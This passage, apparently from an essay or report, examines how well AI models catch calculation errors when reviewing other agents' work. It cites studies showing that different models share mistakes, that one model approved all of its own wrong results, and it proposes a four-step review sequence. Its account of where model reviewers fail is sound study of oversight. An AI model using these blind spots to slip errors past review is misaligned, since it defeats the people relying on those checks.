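| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the mistake in all 20 of its own calculations. As a reviewer that saw only the result, it approved all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the wrong number instead. Its overall score did not reveal this weakness, because it had found 99% of the planted errors in the main test.

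Luna usually made the correction in its own work but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out. A reviewer can therefore know a definition and still not notice that someone else has ignored it. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that models can share a misunderstanding but not how often they do.

The same mistake also appears in models from different companies. In the main test, wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b all matched the result of a calculation without the correction. A matching number does not prove that a model omitted the correction, but Nusrat confirmed that Claude did from the text of its answers.

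Evidence from other subjects suggests that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

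*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the problem for numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move together perfectly. With n answers and a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent answers:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so answers from 30 models are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent answers. Answers from two models are equivalent to about 1.26. Asking the same model twice is equivalent to only 1.05, because its errors had a correlation of 0.906 between runs.

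*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found a higher average correlation, 0.77. Forecasts probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Neither correlation measures how often models misread a financial term in the same way, which is a different kind of mistake.

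Choosing a model from another company as the reviewer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong. But the small models that made numerical estimates were not clearly more alike within a family than between families. The paper also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

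Stronger models may be a poor safeguard against misreadings in particular, since the stronger agents in *MBABench-2.0* made no fewer of them. If several strong models misread the same instruction, they could all approve the same wrong quantity.

Different reviewers still find different errors. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together found 93. Using several reviewers also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If three reviewers each wrongly flagged a different 4% of correct formulas, a person would have to check 12% of them. A second model is therefore more useful for finding things to investigate than for confirming that a number is right.

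### A review sequence

These results support a sequence of four steps. Suppose an agent reports that a retailer's inventory turnover was 6 last year. The retailer's reporting manual defines inventory turnover as cost of goods sold divided by average inventory. It had revenue of $90 million, cost of goods sold of $60 million and average inventory of $15 million.

1. The agent writes a definition beside each input. It describes the $90 million as "sales for the year".
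2. The reviewer compares each definition with the source. The manual says cost of goods sold, so the agent used the wrong quantity.
3. Someone who has not seen the agent's working recalculates the result from the manual and the accounts. They get 60/15, or 4.
4. The reviewer changes one input. Raising revenue by 10% without changing costs should leave turnover at 4, but the agent's result rises from 6 to 6.6.

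The evidence for each step is uneven, and none of these experiments tested all four together.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write the definitions | Models gave fewer unjustified numbers when Ko and colleagues had them read stored definitions step by step | Partly tested, on models |
| Compare with the source | Lijo's reviewer corrected all 20 wrong figures whose source lines it looked up | Tested on one model |
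| Recalculate independently | Luna found all 44 missing factors without the working, but raised more false alarms | Tested on models, in medical physics |
| Vary one input | Property tests have found software bugs, and algebra shows which errors a change exposes | Reasonable, but untested for this use |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 recalculated the radiotherapy cases independently and approved every wrong result, so a recalculation needs a definition from the source. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, should finish it before seeing the agent's working, then use the working to investigate any difference. This could reduce the false alarms that come from judging a result alone, although Nusrat did not test the two views together.

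The reviewer should compare the definitions even if the recalculated number matches, because a small error may fall within the margin and two errors may cancel out. If the definition is wrong, the reviewer needs to be able to explain why. *AuditBench* found that models had trouble explaining the errors they detected in financial statements and citing the relevant accounting standards.

Sometimes the source itself is unclear. Thorne also asked models to calculate interest by the "bank method", but describes it in two ways. Both use a 360-day year, but the first counts every month as 30 days and the second counts the actual days in the month. On a $10,000 loan at 6%, the interest for a 31-day month is $50.00 under the first description and $51.67 under the second. Thorne marked models wrong for dividing the annual rate by 12, which gives the same $50.00 as the first description. A reviewer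 who finds conflicting definitions should ask whoever requested the number which one applies.
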